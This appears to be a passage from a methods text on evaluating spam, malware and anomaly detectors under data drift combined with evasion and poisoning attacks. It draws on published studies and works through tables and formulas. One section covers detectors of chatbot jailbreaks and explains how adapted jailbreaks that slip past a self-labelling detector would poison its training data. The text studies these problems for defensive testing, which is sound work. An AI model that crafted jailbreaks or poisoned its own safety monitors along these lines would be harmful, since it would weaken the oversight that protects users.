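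A much stronger attack can turn the interaction negative. If the attack lowers spam scores by 3, the filter misses 90.8% of spam on the old data and 96.6% on the new. The interaction is then −1.5 points, because the attack alone gets so much spam past the filter that drift can add few further misses. A negative interaction therefore need not mean that drift has made the filter safer, so the tester should always publish the four miss rates along with the effects.

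### Choosing the threshold

A tester who reports only misses can make a well-run filter look worse than a neglected one. Suppose that 1,000 new messages arrive, half of them spam, and that a false positive counts ten times as much as a miss, as Fawcett assumed. Under attack, the old threshold produces about 17 false positives and 125 misses, for a weighted error total of about 295. The reset threshold produces 5 false positives and about 216 misses, which lowers the total to about 265. Without an attack, resetting lowers the total from about 190 to 110. The operator was right to reset the threshold in both cases, even though the filter then misses far more of the attacked spam.

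The test should treat the threshold as the operator will. If nobody will adjust the filter, the test should keep the old threshold and report both error rates. If the operator checks the false positive rate every month, the test should reset the threshold monthly, using only legitimate mail that the operator would have had by then. A tester who is unsure can report both versions, reusing the same attack samples if the attack does not depend on the threshold.

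### Dividing up the interaction

The interaction between drift and the attack belongs to neither alone, so the figure for each depends on which one the tester introduces first. If drift comes first, it accounts for 7.3 of the total 38.4 points and the attack for the remaining 31.1. If the attack comes first, it accounts for 20.3 points and drift for 18.1.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each contribution over all possible orders. With two factors, each receives half of the interaction:

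- drift: (7.3 + 18.1) / 2 = 12.7 points
- attack: (20.3 + 31.1) / 2 = 25.7 points

The order-dependence is a general problem. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* because changing the annotators before the scanners could give a different answer than changing the scanners first.

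The Shapley split is a fair way to summarize the total, but it does not predict how much a remedy would lower the miss rate. The miss rate would fall by 18.1 points if the designer could undo the drift while the attack continued, and by 31.1 points if the attack stopped while the drift remained. Neither reduction equals the Shapley figure, so the differences between cells are more useful for deciding what to fix first.

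A tester can also treat changes in legitimate mail and in unmanipulated spam as separate factors, by testing new legitimate mail with old spam and old legitimate mail with new spam. With the attack as a third factor, there are eight combinations and six possible orders in which to change the factors. Each further factor doubles the number of combinations, so it is best to keep the number of factors small.

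### The split depends on how the attack is defined

The attack in the example always lowers spam scores by 1. Suppose instead that spammers imitate current legitimate mail, moving the mean spam score a quarter of the way towards the current legitimate mean. On the old data, the mean spam score falls from 4 to 3, as before. On the new data, the legitimate mean is 0.5, so the gap is 3.5 and the mean spam score falls only to 3.125. With the threshold reset, the filter misses 38.3% of the spam instead of 43.1%.

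| | Fixed attack | Imitation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drift effect | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Attack effect | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Interaction | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| Total | 38.4 | 33.6 |
| Shapley share of drift | 12.7 | 10.3 |
| Shapley share of attack | 25.7 | 23.3 |

(The figures are in percentage points, and the second column does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The two attacks are indistinguishable on old mail. They differ only in the fourth cell, so the whole difference appears in the interaction. With the old threshold, the imitation attack would become weaker over time. The filter would miss 21.2% of the attacked spam on the new data, down from 25.0%, for an interaction of −3.8 points. Biggio and colleagues proposed making the attack a function of the unmanipulated data at time t. As this example shows, the tester has to state which function, because otherwise the share of the harm due to drift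 has no definite value.

### Miss rate and attack success rate

Many security papers report the attack success rate, which counts only malicious samples that the classifier catches when they are unaltered. Let m be the miss rate without the attack and s the attack success rate. If the attack never causes the filter to catch a message it would otherwise have missed, then

miss rate under attack = m + (1 − m) s

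and therefore

s = (miss rate under attack − m) / (1 − m)

For example, in the first version of the attack, the filter with the reset threshold misses 120 of 1,000 new spam messages before any alteration and catches 880. The attack gets 311 of those 880 through, a success rate of 35.3%. On the old data, it gets 203 of 953 through, or 21.3%. The success rate has risen by 14.0 points, while the miss rate under attack has risen by 18.1 points.

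The attack success rate leaves out the 120 messages that the filter already misses because of its threshold. This can make a badly outdated filter look secure. Suppose one filter misses 60% of unaltered spam and an attack succeeds against 20% of the rest, so it misses 68% in total. Another filter misses 5% of unaltered spam and the attack succeeds against 30% of the rest, so it misses 33.5% in total. The first filter would rank as more secure by attack success rate, even though it misses about twice as much spam.

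The success rate is also calculated over a different group of messages in each period. After drift, the messages that the filter still catches tend to be those with the highest scores, which are harder to disguise. The attack could appear to weaken only because its easiest targets are no longer counted. Reporting m next to s avoids this confusion by letting the reader work out the miss rate under attack.

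Some attacks make messages easier to detect, for instance when a spammer inserts words that the filter associates with spam. If a share r of the previously missed messages becomes detectable after alteration, the formula becomes m + (1 − m) s − m r.

Whether drift and the attack interact depends on the measure. If the attack success rate had stayed at 21.3% on the new data, the filter would have missed 30.8% of the attacked spam. Drift would then have left the attack's strength unchanged as measured by success rate, but the interaction in percentage points of missed spam would have been −1.6, because the attack would have had less caught spam to act on.

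### How precise the effects are

The interaction combines four measured rates, so it is less certain than any one of them. The tester can reduce the uncertainty by pairing each altered message with its original. The attack effect then depends only on messages that the filter catches in one form but not the other, and chance differences between two separate samples of spam no longer affect it.

With 500 spam messages from each period, the 95% confidence interval for the 10.8-point interaction is about 5 to 16 points if the messages are paired, and about 4 to 17 if they are not. The tester can't pair old messages with new ones, because they are different messages. To compare two filters, the tester should run both on the same messages in all four cells.

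Those intervals assume that messages are independent and that the threshold is known exactly, and neither assumption is safe. If the 500 messages in each period came from 50 campaigns of ten nearly identical messages, the paired interval would be roughly three times as wide and would include zero. The threshold is uncertain because it depends on a few high-scoring legitimate messages, only about ten out of 1,000 when the false positive rate is set to 1%. In the example, this uncertainty alone could put the miss rate on attacked new mail anywhere from about 34% to 52%.

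Resampling whole blocks of time accounts for both problems:

1. Divide the old and new periods into blocks, such as weeks, and keep each campaign or conversation within one block where possible.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until each period has as many blocks as before. Keep every spam message together with its altered version.
3. If the test resets the threshold, set it again from the resampled legitimate mail.
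4. Recalculate the four miss rates, the three effects and the Shapley shares.
5. Repeat this about 2,000 times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

A month contains only four or five weekly blocks, too few for a reliable confidence interval. Using a longer period or daily blocks provides more blocks to resample, but daily blocks may split a campaign that lasts several days.

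Resampling also cannot show whether a different pair of months would give a similar result. The tester should therefore repeat the whole comparison from several start dates, keeping the same interval between old and new mail, and publish the effects for each date. If the interaction is 11 points from January to June but −2 points from February to July, the average is 4.5 points, which is far from both results.

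### Methods that attribute lost performance

Researchers outside security have developed ways to explain why a model performs worse on new data. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use Shapley values to divide the change in performance among the distributions that generate the data. They list the distributions that might have changed and estimate performance for every combination of old and new versions. Each distribution's share is the average effect of switching it from old to new, taken over all the orders in which the distributions could be switched. The shares add up to the total change, and a distribution that has not changed has a share of zero.

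One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how part of an increase in error can be attributed to a change that is harmless by itself. A model predicts Y by multiplying X by a fixed slope. Suppose that this slope is 1 and correct at first, that X has variance 1, and that its mean rises from 1 to 2. The model is still correct, so its error does not grow. If only the true slope changes, rising to 1.5, the mean squared error grows by 0.5. If both change, it grows by 1.25. Their formulas attribute 0.875 of this increase to the change in slope and 0.375, or 30%, to the change in X, because the change in X magnifies the effect of the change in slope.

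In real data, researchers usually have only two of the four cells: performance before any change and after all of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate the missing cells by giving more weight to old samples that resemble new ones. Their method assumes that the researcher knows which variables influence which others and has observed all of them. It also requires the old data to cover everything that can occur in the new data. A misspelling newly invented by spammers violates this requirement, because no weighting of old messages can produce it. A security tester who simulates the attack can measure performance in the missing cells directly, without reweighting.

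Cai and colleagues use a different breakdown, which passes through a set of examples common to both periods. They train a classifier to tell old examples from new ones and give the most weight to those it finds hard to place. They then divide the loss of performance into three parts:

1. Some familiar but difficult examples have become more common.
2. Examples with the same features now have different labels.
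3. The model does badly on examples that were rare or absent before.

In one test, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between features and labels. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education, which differs between the two states, out of the features, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The common examples could be defined in other ways, but they found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice.

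Neither drift nor attack corresponds to one of these three parts. If a spammer pads an advertisement until its features match ordinary business mail, those features belong to spam more often than before, which falls under the second part. The third part includes both a misspelling invented by an attacker and an unfamiliar newsletter that arrives through drift. The method is therefore better suited to explaining the effect of drift, by comparing old and new mail before the simulated attack.

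Newer work addresses the lack of overlap more explicitly. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed relation between features and labels is not well defined when the two data sets cover different inputs, and proposes a replacement. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains one classifier to guess which data set an example came from using its features, and another using its features and label. If knowing the label improves the guess, the relation between features and labels has changed. But when the features alone are almost enough to identify the data set, the label can add little, and Oda treats a small improvement as inconclusive. In email, leftover temporal cues would cause this problem. Oda's method measures how much the data sets differ, but a large difference need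 not harm a particular filter.

Other methods look for more detailed causes. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, trace lost performance to a small number of features. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether any subgroup has an unacceptably large loss in performance that the average hides, such as the few users who have just joined many newsletters. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *ShapShift*, attribute changes in a model's average prediction to changes in the proportions of subgroups, and report how much remains unexplained. In a cancer data set, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% depending on which of 100 decision trees they used to define the subgroups. Applied to legitimate mail alone, their method could show whether newsletters accounted for a rise in the average spam score.

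The results of such methods can be noisy. Gordaliza and colleagues studied software that outlines lesions in brain scans of 53 patients. When they trained it on one annotator's outlines and tested it on another's, the method attributed 7.4 percentage points of change to the annotators, with a spread of ±8.9, and 1.6 ± 7.1 points to the scanners, which the experiment was not meant to change. They suspect that the annotators had worked on different cases. A tester who builds the four cells avoids that uncertainty when measuring the attack's effect, because the altered and unaltered messages come from the same originals.

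### Attack-aware filters on later email

When a test uses later mail but has no separate cells, it is hard to tell where a filter's advantage comes from. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) trained spam filters to anticipate attacks. They modelled filtering as a game in which the designer chooses the filter's weights while the senders change their messages, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The resulting filters correspond to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. They built Nash versions of logistic regression and the SVM.

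One of their experiments has four cells, but it compares training methods instead of dates. These are the F1 scores for logistic regression on mail from an email provider:

| | Ordinary filter | Nash filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered mail | 0.957 | 0.924 |
| Mail altered by the simulated senders | 0.912 | 0.925 |

The attack reduced the ordinary filter's performance by 0.045 and did not affect the Nash filter's, but the Nash filter performed worse before the attack. All the mail in the experiment came from the early part of the collection, so the results provide little evidence about drift.

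In a case study, Brückner and colleagues tested the filters on later mail without simulating an attack. They used four collections, three of them spanning several years, and divided the test mail from each into 20 blocks by date. For each block, they compared the filters using a paired t-test over 20 training samples. Nash logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary version in 59 of the 80 blocks and worse in 5. The Nash SVM did better than the ordinary SVM in 65 and worse in 2. This is strong evidence that the Nash filters worked better on those collections, although the 80 results are not independent. The t-tests also accounted only for variation between training samples, not between the messages in a block.

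The experiment does not show that the Nash filters' advantage came from resisting attacks. Between the early and later mail, spammers may have adapted to filters, but the products advertised in spam and the legitimate mail also changed. Preparing a filter for altered messages might help it with any unfamiliar mail, or might simply keep it from relying too heavily on a few words when it has little training data. In a separate test, the advantage was greatest with small training sets and shrank as the sets grew, which fits the second explanation. The filters performed similarly on the TREC 2007 mail, which covers only about three months. Brückner and colleagues suggest that this mail had hardly changed, which would explain why there was little to gain but not which kind of change mattered in the other collections.

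A tester could help separate drift from attack by running both filters on later legitimate mail combined with early spam, and then on early legitimate mail combined with later spam. If the Nash filter's advantage appeared in the first combination, resistance to spammers' new tricks could not explain it. Reporting false positives and misses separately, rather than combining them in F1, would be even simpler. One of the collections would still be hard to interpret because its legitimate mail came from public mailing lists and much of its spam from a spam trap.

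The Nash model also allows senders to alter legitimate mail, but at equilibrium they hardly do. For the email provider's mail, Nash logistic regression implied an average of 0.7 added and 1.0 deleted words per legitimate message, compared with 22.5 and 31.2 per spam message. Brückner and colleagues note that newsletter senders may be an exception in practice, because they have to avoid triggering filters. In a four-cell test, a newsletter that drops the word "free" to avoid being filtered should count as natural drift, since its sender wants the filter to classify it correctly.

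### EXE-Bench and the missing fourth cell

Malware researchers have more often studied drift and attacks separately than together. *TIF* (2025), a study of Android malware detectors over time, leaves deliberate attacks on the detector to future work and notes that splitting data by date does not separate the causes of drift. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) measures both drift and attacks for 30 Windows malware detectors, but not in combination.

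They trained every detector on programs from 2017 or earlier. Where possible, they set the threshold for a false positive rate of 1% and kept it for later data. They then calculated four scores from 0 to 1:

- The performance score is F1 on programs from the training period.
- The temporal score is the average F1 on programs dated from 2019 to 2022.
- The robustness score summarizes how much altered malware the detector still catches as the attacker changes more bytes.
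- The inference score measures speed.

To measure robustness, Ponte and colleagues attacked 5,000 malicious programs from the training period by overwriting or inserting content that does not affect how a program runs. Each attack could query the detector up to 500 times. Some of the inserted content came from legitimate programs newer than the malware. Because all the attacked malware came from the training period, the benchmark covers old and new data without an attack, but does not cover new data with an attack.

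These are the scores of four detectors:

| Detector | Performance | Temporal | Robustness | Overall, including speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmberGBDT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

NGramConv has the second-highest temporal score of all 30 detectors but almost no resistance to these attacks, so a designer cannot use one score as a substitute for the other. *REPLICANT*, which measures attack success on ageing and retrained detectors, also describes adaptation to drift and robustness to attack as "largely orthogonal".

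The overall score is the plain average of the four, so a detector's result on new data under attack does not affect its rank. Readers cannot estimate that result by adding up the other losses, because the temporal score uses F1 and the robustness score uses the detection rate. Even if both used the same metric, the sum could be badly wrong. In the Gaussian example, if the threshold stays at 2.33 and the malicious scores drift down by 0.5 while the legitimate ones stay the same, the miss rates are again 4.7%, 12.0%, 25.0% and 43.1%. Adding the losses from the first three gives an estimate of 32.3% for the fourth cell, which is 10.8 points too low.

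The temporal score also depends on how it is averaged over time. Ponte and colleagues weight each period by its number of programs, unlike the area under time (AUT) used in *TESSERACT*. In their example, a period with 2 programs and an F1 of 0 is followed by one with 100 programs and an F1 of 0.8. The AUT is 0.4, while the weighted average is 0.78. Weighting prevents a few programs from dominating the result, but it gives more influence to periods with many programs. In this benchmark, the last of the ten periods holds 18,864 of the 43,504 programs, or 43%.

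Ponte and colleagues could fill the missing cell by running the existing attacks on malware from each later period, with the same byte limits and number of queries. If each of the ten periods has enough suitable malware, they could attack 500 programs from each, for a total of 5,000, as many as they have already attacked. They would then need to report the miss rate with and without the attack for every period, along with the false positive rate at the fixed threshold.

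## Testing a classifier that is retrained as its data change

Operators often retrain a classifier to keep up with drift. The tester then has to evaluate a series of classifiers, each trained on the data and labels the operator had received by then. Retraining may weaken an attack by making the attacker's knowledge outdated. It may also let the attacker influence what the classifier learns.

### Schedules, labels and access to the training data

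Before starting the simulation, the tester has to decide when the operator retrains, how many new labels are available each time, where the labels come from, and whether the attacker can get samples into the training data.

An operator may never retrain, retrain at fixed intervals, or retrain only when a drift detector signals a change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared these schedules using four kinds of classifier and 20 combinations of malware families. Retraining on a signal was far more accurate than never retraining. It was almost as accurate as retraining at fixed intervals and required fewer retrained models. None of the 400 experiments included a simulated attack. When retraining depends on a drift detector, attackers can target the detector as well as the classifier. *Empirical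 Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) shows that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors.

The label budget is the number of new samples whose true class the operator can learn in each period. According to *Trident*, the most common response to drift in malware detection is to have experts periodically label selected new samples and then retrain the classifier. The selection often favours samples that look unfamiliar, which can increase an attacker's influence. Suppose 10,000 samples arrive in a month, 100 of them from an attacker, and the operator can label 400. If the operator chooses at random, about four of the labelled samples (1%) will be the attacker's. If the operator chooses the 400 most unusual samples and these include all 100 of the attacker's, the share is 25%. The tester should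 therefore record the attacker's share of the training data as well as of the traffic.

Experts usually label samples accurately but slowly. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) points to long queues for automated malware analysis and a shortage of human analysts. A classifier can also label new samples itself, immediately and without human effort, but it then risks learning from its own wrong labels.

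Attackers can rarely edit an existing training database. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that they may still be able to supply new data, because researchers collect malware for training from public repositories and from honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attacks. Spam traps have the same weakness. A spammer with accounts at an email provider could also mark his own messages as legitimate.

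### The order of events in each period

For a spam filter that the operator retrains monthly, the tester can simulate each month as follows:

1. Draw the month's unmanipulated messages from the baseline. Create the attack samples using only what the attacker knows at that time.
2. Classify all the messages with the filter and threshold already in use, and count the errors using the final, corrected labels.
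3. Select messages for labelling within the budget, and release only those labels that would have arrived by the end of the month.
4. Assemble the training data. Include the attacker's samples if they could have reached it.
5. Retrain the filter and, if the operator would do so, reset the threshold on legitimate messages kept out of the training data.
6. Put the new filter into use for the next month, and update the attacker's knowledge according to the chosen lag.

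Classification has to come before retraining. Otherwise the filter may already have learned from the messages on which the tester measures its errors.

The tester also has to decide which attack samples to add to the training data after the filter has classified them, and with what labels. In practice, users report some of the spam that gets through, so the filter gradually learns from the attack. A simulation that never adds attack samples to the training data may underestimate how well the filter recovers, while one that adds all of them with correct labels will probably overestimate it.

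Once attack samples can enter the training data, a four-cell comparison of drift and attack requires two copies of the filter, one retrained with the attack samples and one without. The copies start identical but differ from the second month onwards. If both runs used the same retrained filter, the "without attack" results would include some of the attack's effect.

### How attack success changes as a detector ages

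*REPLICANT* tested seven kinds of Android malware detector without retraining them as the data changed. The dataset contained 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. The researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022, then attacked them using malware from the same year and from later years. The attacker could submit each app to the detector up to 20 times and saw only its verdict. For comparison, the researchers also ran an attack with randomly chosen changes.

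| Malware tested | Attack success | Success with random changes | Unaltered malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same year as training | 70.0% | 46.2% | 35.6% |
| One year later | 78.7% | 58.9% | 63.8% |
| Two years later | 89.4% | 77.1% | 86.6% |
| Three years later | 95.4% | 87.6% | 95.0% |

(The last column covers only detectors trained on 2021 apps, as do the attack results for the third year.)

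The random attack improved even more than the learned one, so most of the increase probably came from the ageing of the detectors rather than the attacker's skill. The researchers attacked only malware that every detector caught when it was unaltered, so the increase does not come from counting malware that the detectors had already missed.

The attack succeeds more often against an old detector but adds fewer misses, because the detector already misses most malware. If the attack success rates applied to all the malware that an average detector caught, the attack would raise the miss rate in the training year from 35.6% to about 81%, or 45 percentage points. Three years later, it would raise the rate from 95.0% to 99.8%, or less than five points. These are rough estimates, because malware caught by every detector is not typical of all malware. The rise in misses of unaltered malware may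 also include some real evasion.

### Updating a detector and hardening it

Adding new samples to the training data helps a detector cope with drift. Adversarial training, which adds altered malware with the correct label, is meant to help it resist attacks. *REPLICANT* compares five ways of using these methods from 2022 to 2024. The updates used 400 labelled samples a month, chosen because the detector was unsure about them.

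| Treatment of the detector | F1 over time | Attack success, full knowledge | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly update on new samples | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened at the start, no update | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened at the start, then updated monthly | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Updated monthly on new samples and altered new malware | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

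(All figures are averages over time, computed as an area under time.)

Monthly updates nearly doubled F1 but barely reduced attack success, whereas hardening almost eliminated successful attacks but left F1 low. When the researchers updated a hardened detector on ordinary new samples, attack success rose again to about 20%. A likely reason is that the new samples contained no altered malware, so retraining did not reinforce the detector's resistance. Adding altered versions of each month's new malware to the updates preserved almost all of the gain in F1 and the resistance to attack.

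The detector that was hardened and never updated would be a poor choice, even though it has the lowest attack success in the table. Its F1 is close to that of the original detectors, which missed between 64% and 95% of unaltered malware in the three years after training. It probably missed most new malware too, so few malware authors would have needed to alter their malware to evade it.

The attackers in this comparison used fixed strategies learned in the training period. Attackers with more current strategies might have done better, so the low figures for hardened detectors are less reassuring.

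Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked each updated detector directly. They used AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that adapts to drift by learning features that look similar in old and new samples. Each month for five months, they retrained it on malware from March to May 2024, older legitimate files and 500 randomly chosen labelled samples from the current month. They then tested it on the following month's samples.

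The tests used two kinds of attack. In an "input attack", the attacker knew everything about the detector and changed the numbers it received, without having to produce a working program. In a "file attack", the attacker saw only the detector's score and altered real programs while keeping them functional.

| Detector | Input attack success | File attack success | Unaltered malware caught | Training time per month |
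|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Hardened against the input attack | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Hardened against the file attack, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| Hardened against the file attack, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Hardening against one attack gave no useful protection from the other, and it did not reliably protect against the same attack with a larger budget. When Li and colleagues let the input attack change each value by four times as much as in training, the attack's success rate against the second detector in the table rose from 3.2% to 75.9%. A tester who reuses the attack from the hardening step will therefore tend to overestimate the classifier's security. The test should include at least one other kind of attack and a larger budget.

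Combining the attack success rate with the share of unaltered malware caught gives a miss rate under the file attack of about 39% for the original detector, 34% for the one hardened on new malware only, and 70% for the one hardened on both old and new malware. The last detector has the lowest attack success but the most missed malware. (These estimates are approximate, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine of their detectors caught, between 54 and 541 samples depending on the month and threshold.)

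The experiment provides little evidence about drift in legitimate data. The legitimate files had no collection dates, so Li and colleagues assumed that their distribution was stable and divided them between the periods. They also did not test a detector without monthly updates, so their figures do not show whether the updates made attacks easier or harder.

### Retraining on a classifier's own labels

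If labels are too slow or expensive to obtain, the operator can let the classifier label its own training data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. The data cover February to December 2023 and contain 19,650 benign prompts from real users and about 3,900 jailbreaks.

A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues compared this fixed detector with versions that they retrained every week, using either true labels for all new prompts or the detector's own labels. They also tried starting with only one week of labelled data. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught:

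| Initial labelled data | False positive rate | Never retrained | Retrained on true labels | Retrained on own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |

When the detector started with a month of labelled data, retraining it on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on true ones. With only a week of labelled data, its own labels worked less well, and the schedule became important. The detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks when retrained on its own labels every month, and 95.5% when retrained every two months, no more than it caught without retraining. With true labels, it caught 99.6% even when retrained every two months. Testing a schedule with true labels could therefore be misleading about how well that schedule would work with the detector's own labels.

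The best choice of training samples also depends on who labels them. Asking experts to label the samples the detector is uncertain about makes sense because it learns the most from them, but these are also the samples it is most likely to mislabel itself. When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector on only the most uncertain half of the prompts, using its own labels, it caught 97.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 99.8% when they used all the prompts and 98.0% when they did not retrain it.

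The good results depend partly on how slowly the jailbreaks changed. About 3,000 of them came from 76 templates that users had posted on a public website. Piet and colleagues drew ten a day, favouring templates that were popular or gaining votes, and combined each with a different harmful request, so a detector could see the same template many times over several weeks. On two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak absent from the data, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that led to harmful answers.

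Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not adapt to it. On this assumption, the changes in the jailbreaks are natural drift, because people wrote them to get past the chatbot's safety training rather than the detector. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a deliberate attack on the detector would do. If an adapted jailbreak got through, the detector would label it benign and train on that label at the next update, so a successful evasion would also poison the training data.

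A classifier that trains on its own labels can also fail without an attacker. Alam and colleagues report that DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector of this kind, did well in its original evaluation. When a later study tested it with a realistic proportion of malware, its errors reinforced each other until its performance suddenly collapsed. Researchers call this self-poisoning. A tester should therefore first run a self-labelling classifier without any attack, to avoid blaming an attacker for a failure that would have happened anyway.

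### Early experiments on gradual poisoning

A classifier that adapts to slow change may also adapt to slow contamination of its training data. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, demonstrated this with a detector for unusual network traffic. They used measurements taken every five minutes on 54 links of Abilene, a network with 12 main nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to learn the main patterns of variation in one week's traffic, then flagged traffic in the following week that did not fit them.

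The simulated attacker controlled one node and planned to flood part of the network. During the week before the flood, the attacker sent extra traffic along the route the flood would take, so that the detector would learn to treat large variations there as normal. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Increasing traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and increasing it by 10% raised the miss rate to 24%.

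Rubinstein and colleagues also tried increasing the extra traffic slowly over several weeks, a strategy they called "Boiling Frog". Growth of 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. An operator could easily mistake this growth for a normal rise in use, and each retraining made the next increase look less unusual. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) later developed a defence for this kind of detector.

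*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a simpler detector, which flags any point more than a distance r from the mean of its training data, called the centroid. The paper works out how far an attacker can shift the centroid. The attacker repeatedly adds points just inside the limit, in the direction of the malicious sample they want accepted. Each point pulls the centroid a little closer to that sample, until the detector accepts the sample.

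The attacker's progress depends on whether the detector forgets old data. Let n be the initial number of training points, i the number of points the attacker adds, and D the distance the centroid moves, measured in multiples of r. If all new points come from the attacker, then

- D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) if the detector keeps all its data
- D = i/n if it keeps a window of fixed size n and removes an average point each time

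With n = 1,000, moving the centroid by 3r takes at least 19,000 points if the detector keeps all the data, but only 3,000 if it uses a fixed window. Keeping all the data offers more protection, but it prevents the detector from adapting to legitimate change, because each new point counts for less than the last.

In an experiment with real web requests, Kloft and Laskov trained a detector on 250 legitimate requests and simulated poisoning for 20 different attacks. The attacker controlled all the new training data. Even the hardest case required only about 88 poisoned requests, or about 35% of the size of the original training set.

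If the attacker supplies only a share v of the new training points, the centroid's expected shift never exceeds v/(1 − v) times r, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the points, the limit is 0.053r. To move the centroid by r, the attacker would need half of the points. Kloft and Laskov also analysed a safeguard that restores a safe version of the detector and pauses learning if the false positive rate rises above a set level.

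These limits assume that legitimate data come from a fixed distribution, so they do not cover data that change over time, which are the usual reason to choose an adaptive detector. Later work has extended poisoning to other classifiers, including support vector machines and detectors of attacks on industrial equipment. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues explain that doing much physical damage to such equipment while evading a neural network detector is difficult, so an attacker may try to poison the detector instead.

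### When contamination looks like better tracking

A small extension of the centroid model shows how drift and poisoning combine. Suppose the detector keeps a running mean c and updates it at each step:

new c = c + h (x − c)

Here x is the average of the new training points, and the learning rate h sets how quickly the detector adapts. The legitimate mean m moves forward by d at every step. An attacker supplies a share v of the training points and always places them a distance r ahead of the running mean, in the direction of the drift.

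The lag is L = m − c, the distance by which the detector trails the legitimate data. On average, the legitimate points lie L ahead of c and the attacker's points lie r ahead of it. One update therefore moves c forward by h[(1 − v)L + v r], while the legitimate mean moves forward by d. The new lag is

new L = L + d − h[(1 − v)L + v r]

The lag stops changing when the two movements are equal, so that d = h[(1 − v)L + v r]. Solving for L gives

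L = (d/h − v r) / (1 − v)

With h = 0.1, d = 0.02 and no attacker, the steady lag is 0.20. If an attacker supplies 5% of the points and r = 1, the lag falls to (0.20 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.158. An operator who saw only the lag would conclude that the detector was tracking legitimate data better.

The contamination nevertheless helps the attacker. Suppose the detector accepts anything within a distance of 1 from its running mean, and the attacker wants it to accept a malicious sample 0.82 ahead of the current legitimate mean. Without contamination, the sample is 1.02 from the running mean and is flagged, but contamination reduces that distance to 0.978, so the detector accepts the sample.

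Checking false positives might not reveal the problem. If legitimate points are spread symmetrically around their mean and become rarer further from it, moving the detector closer to that mean reduces false positives. The safeguard that Kloft and Laskov analysed pauses learning when false positives rise, so this contamination would not trigger it.

The result depends on which way the legitimate data are moving. The table shows how far ahead of the legitimate mean a sample can be before the detector flags it:

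| Legitimate data | No contamination | 5% contamination | Effect of contamination | Change in distance between the two means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moving | 1.000 | 1.053 | 0.053 | From 0 to 0.053 |
| Moving towards the attacker's side | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.042 | From 0.200 to 0.158 |
| Moving away from the attacker's side | 1.200 | 1.263 | 0.063 | From 0.200 to 0.263 |

The attacker gains most when legitimate data move away from the attacker's side, but the detector then becomes visibly worse at tracking them. When the data move towards it, the gain is smaller and the contamination looks like an improvement. A tester should simulate both directions, because a test with stationary data would not show how large the effect is or how it would look to the operator.

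A test lasting only a few updates could make a slow-learning detector look safer than it is. With h = 0.1 and 5% contamination, the lag takes about seven updates to cover half the distance to its new steady value, and about 23 to cover 90%. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles these times, but it does not reduce the final shift if the legitimate data are not moving, because h drops out of the formula when d = 0. Halving the rate also doubles the ordinary lag behind drifting data, from 0.20 to 0.40.

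A real spam filter has thousands of features and no single lag, but the tester can make the same comparison by simulation. The tester retrains one copy of the filter on clean data and another on contaminated data, keeping the legitimate drift, labels and random draws the same wherever possible. After each update, both copies classify the same new messages, including the kind of spam that the poisoning is meant to get past the filter. The tester should report the miss rate for that spam separately, because contamination may improve the filter's overall error rates while letting that spam through.

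## Telling natural change from manipulation in live data

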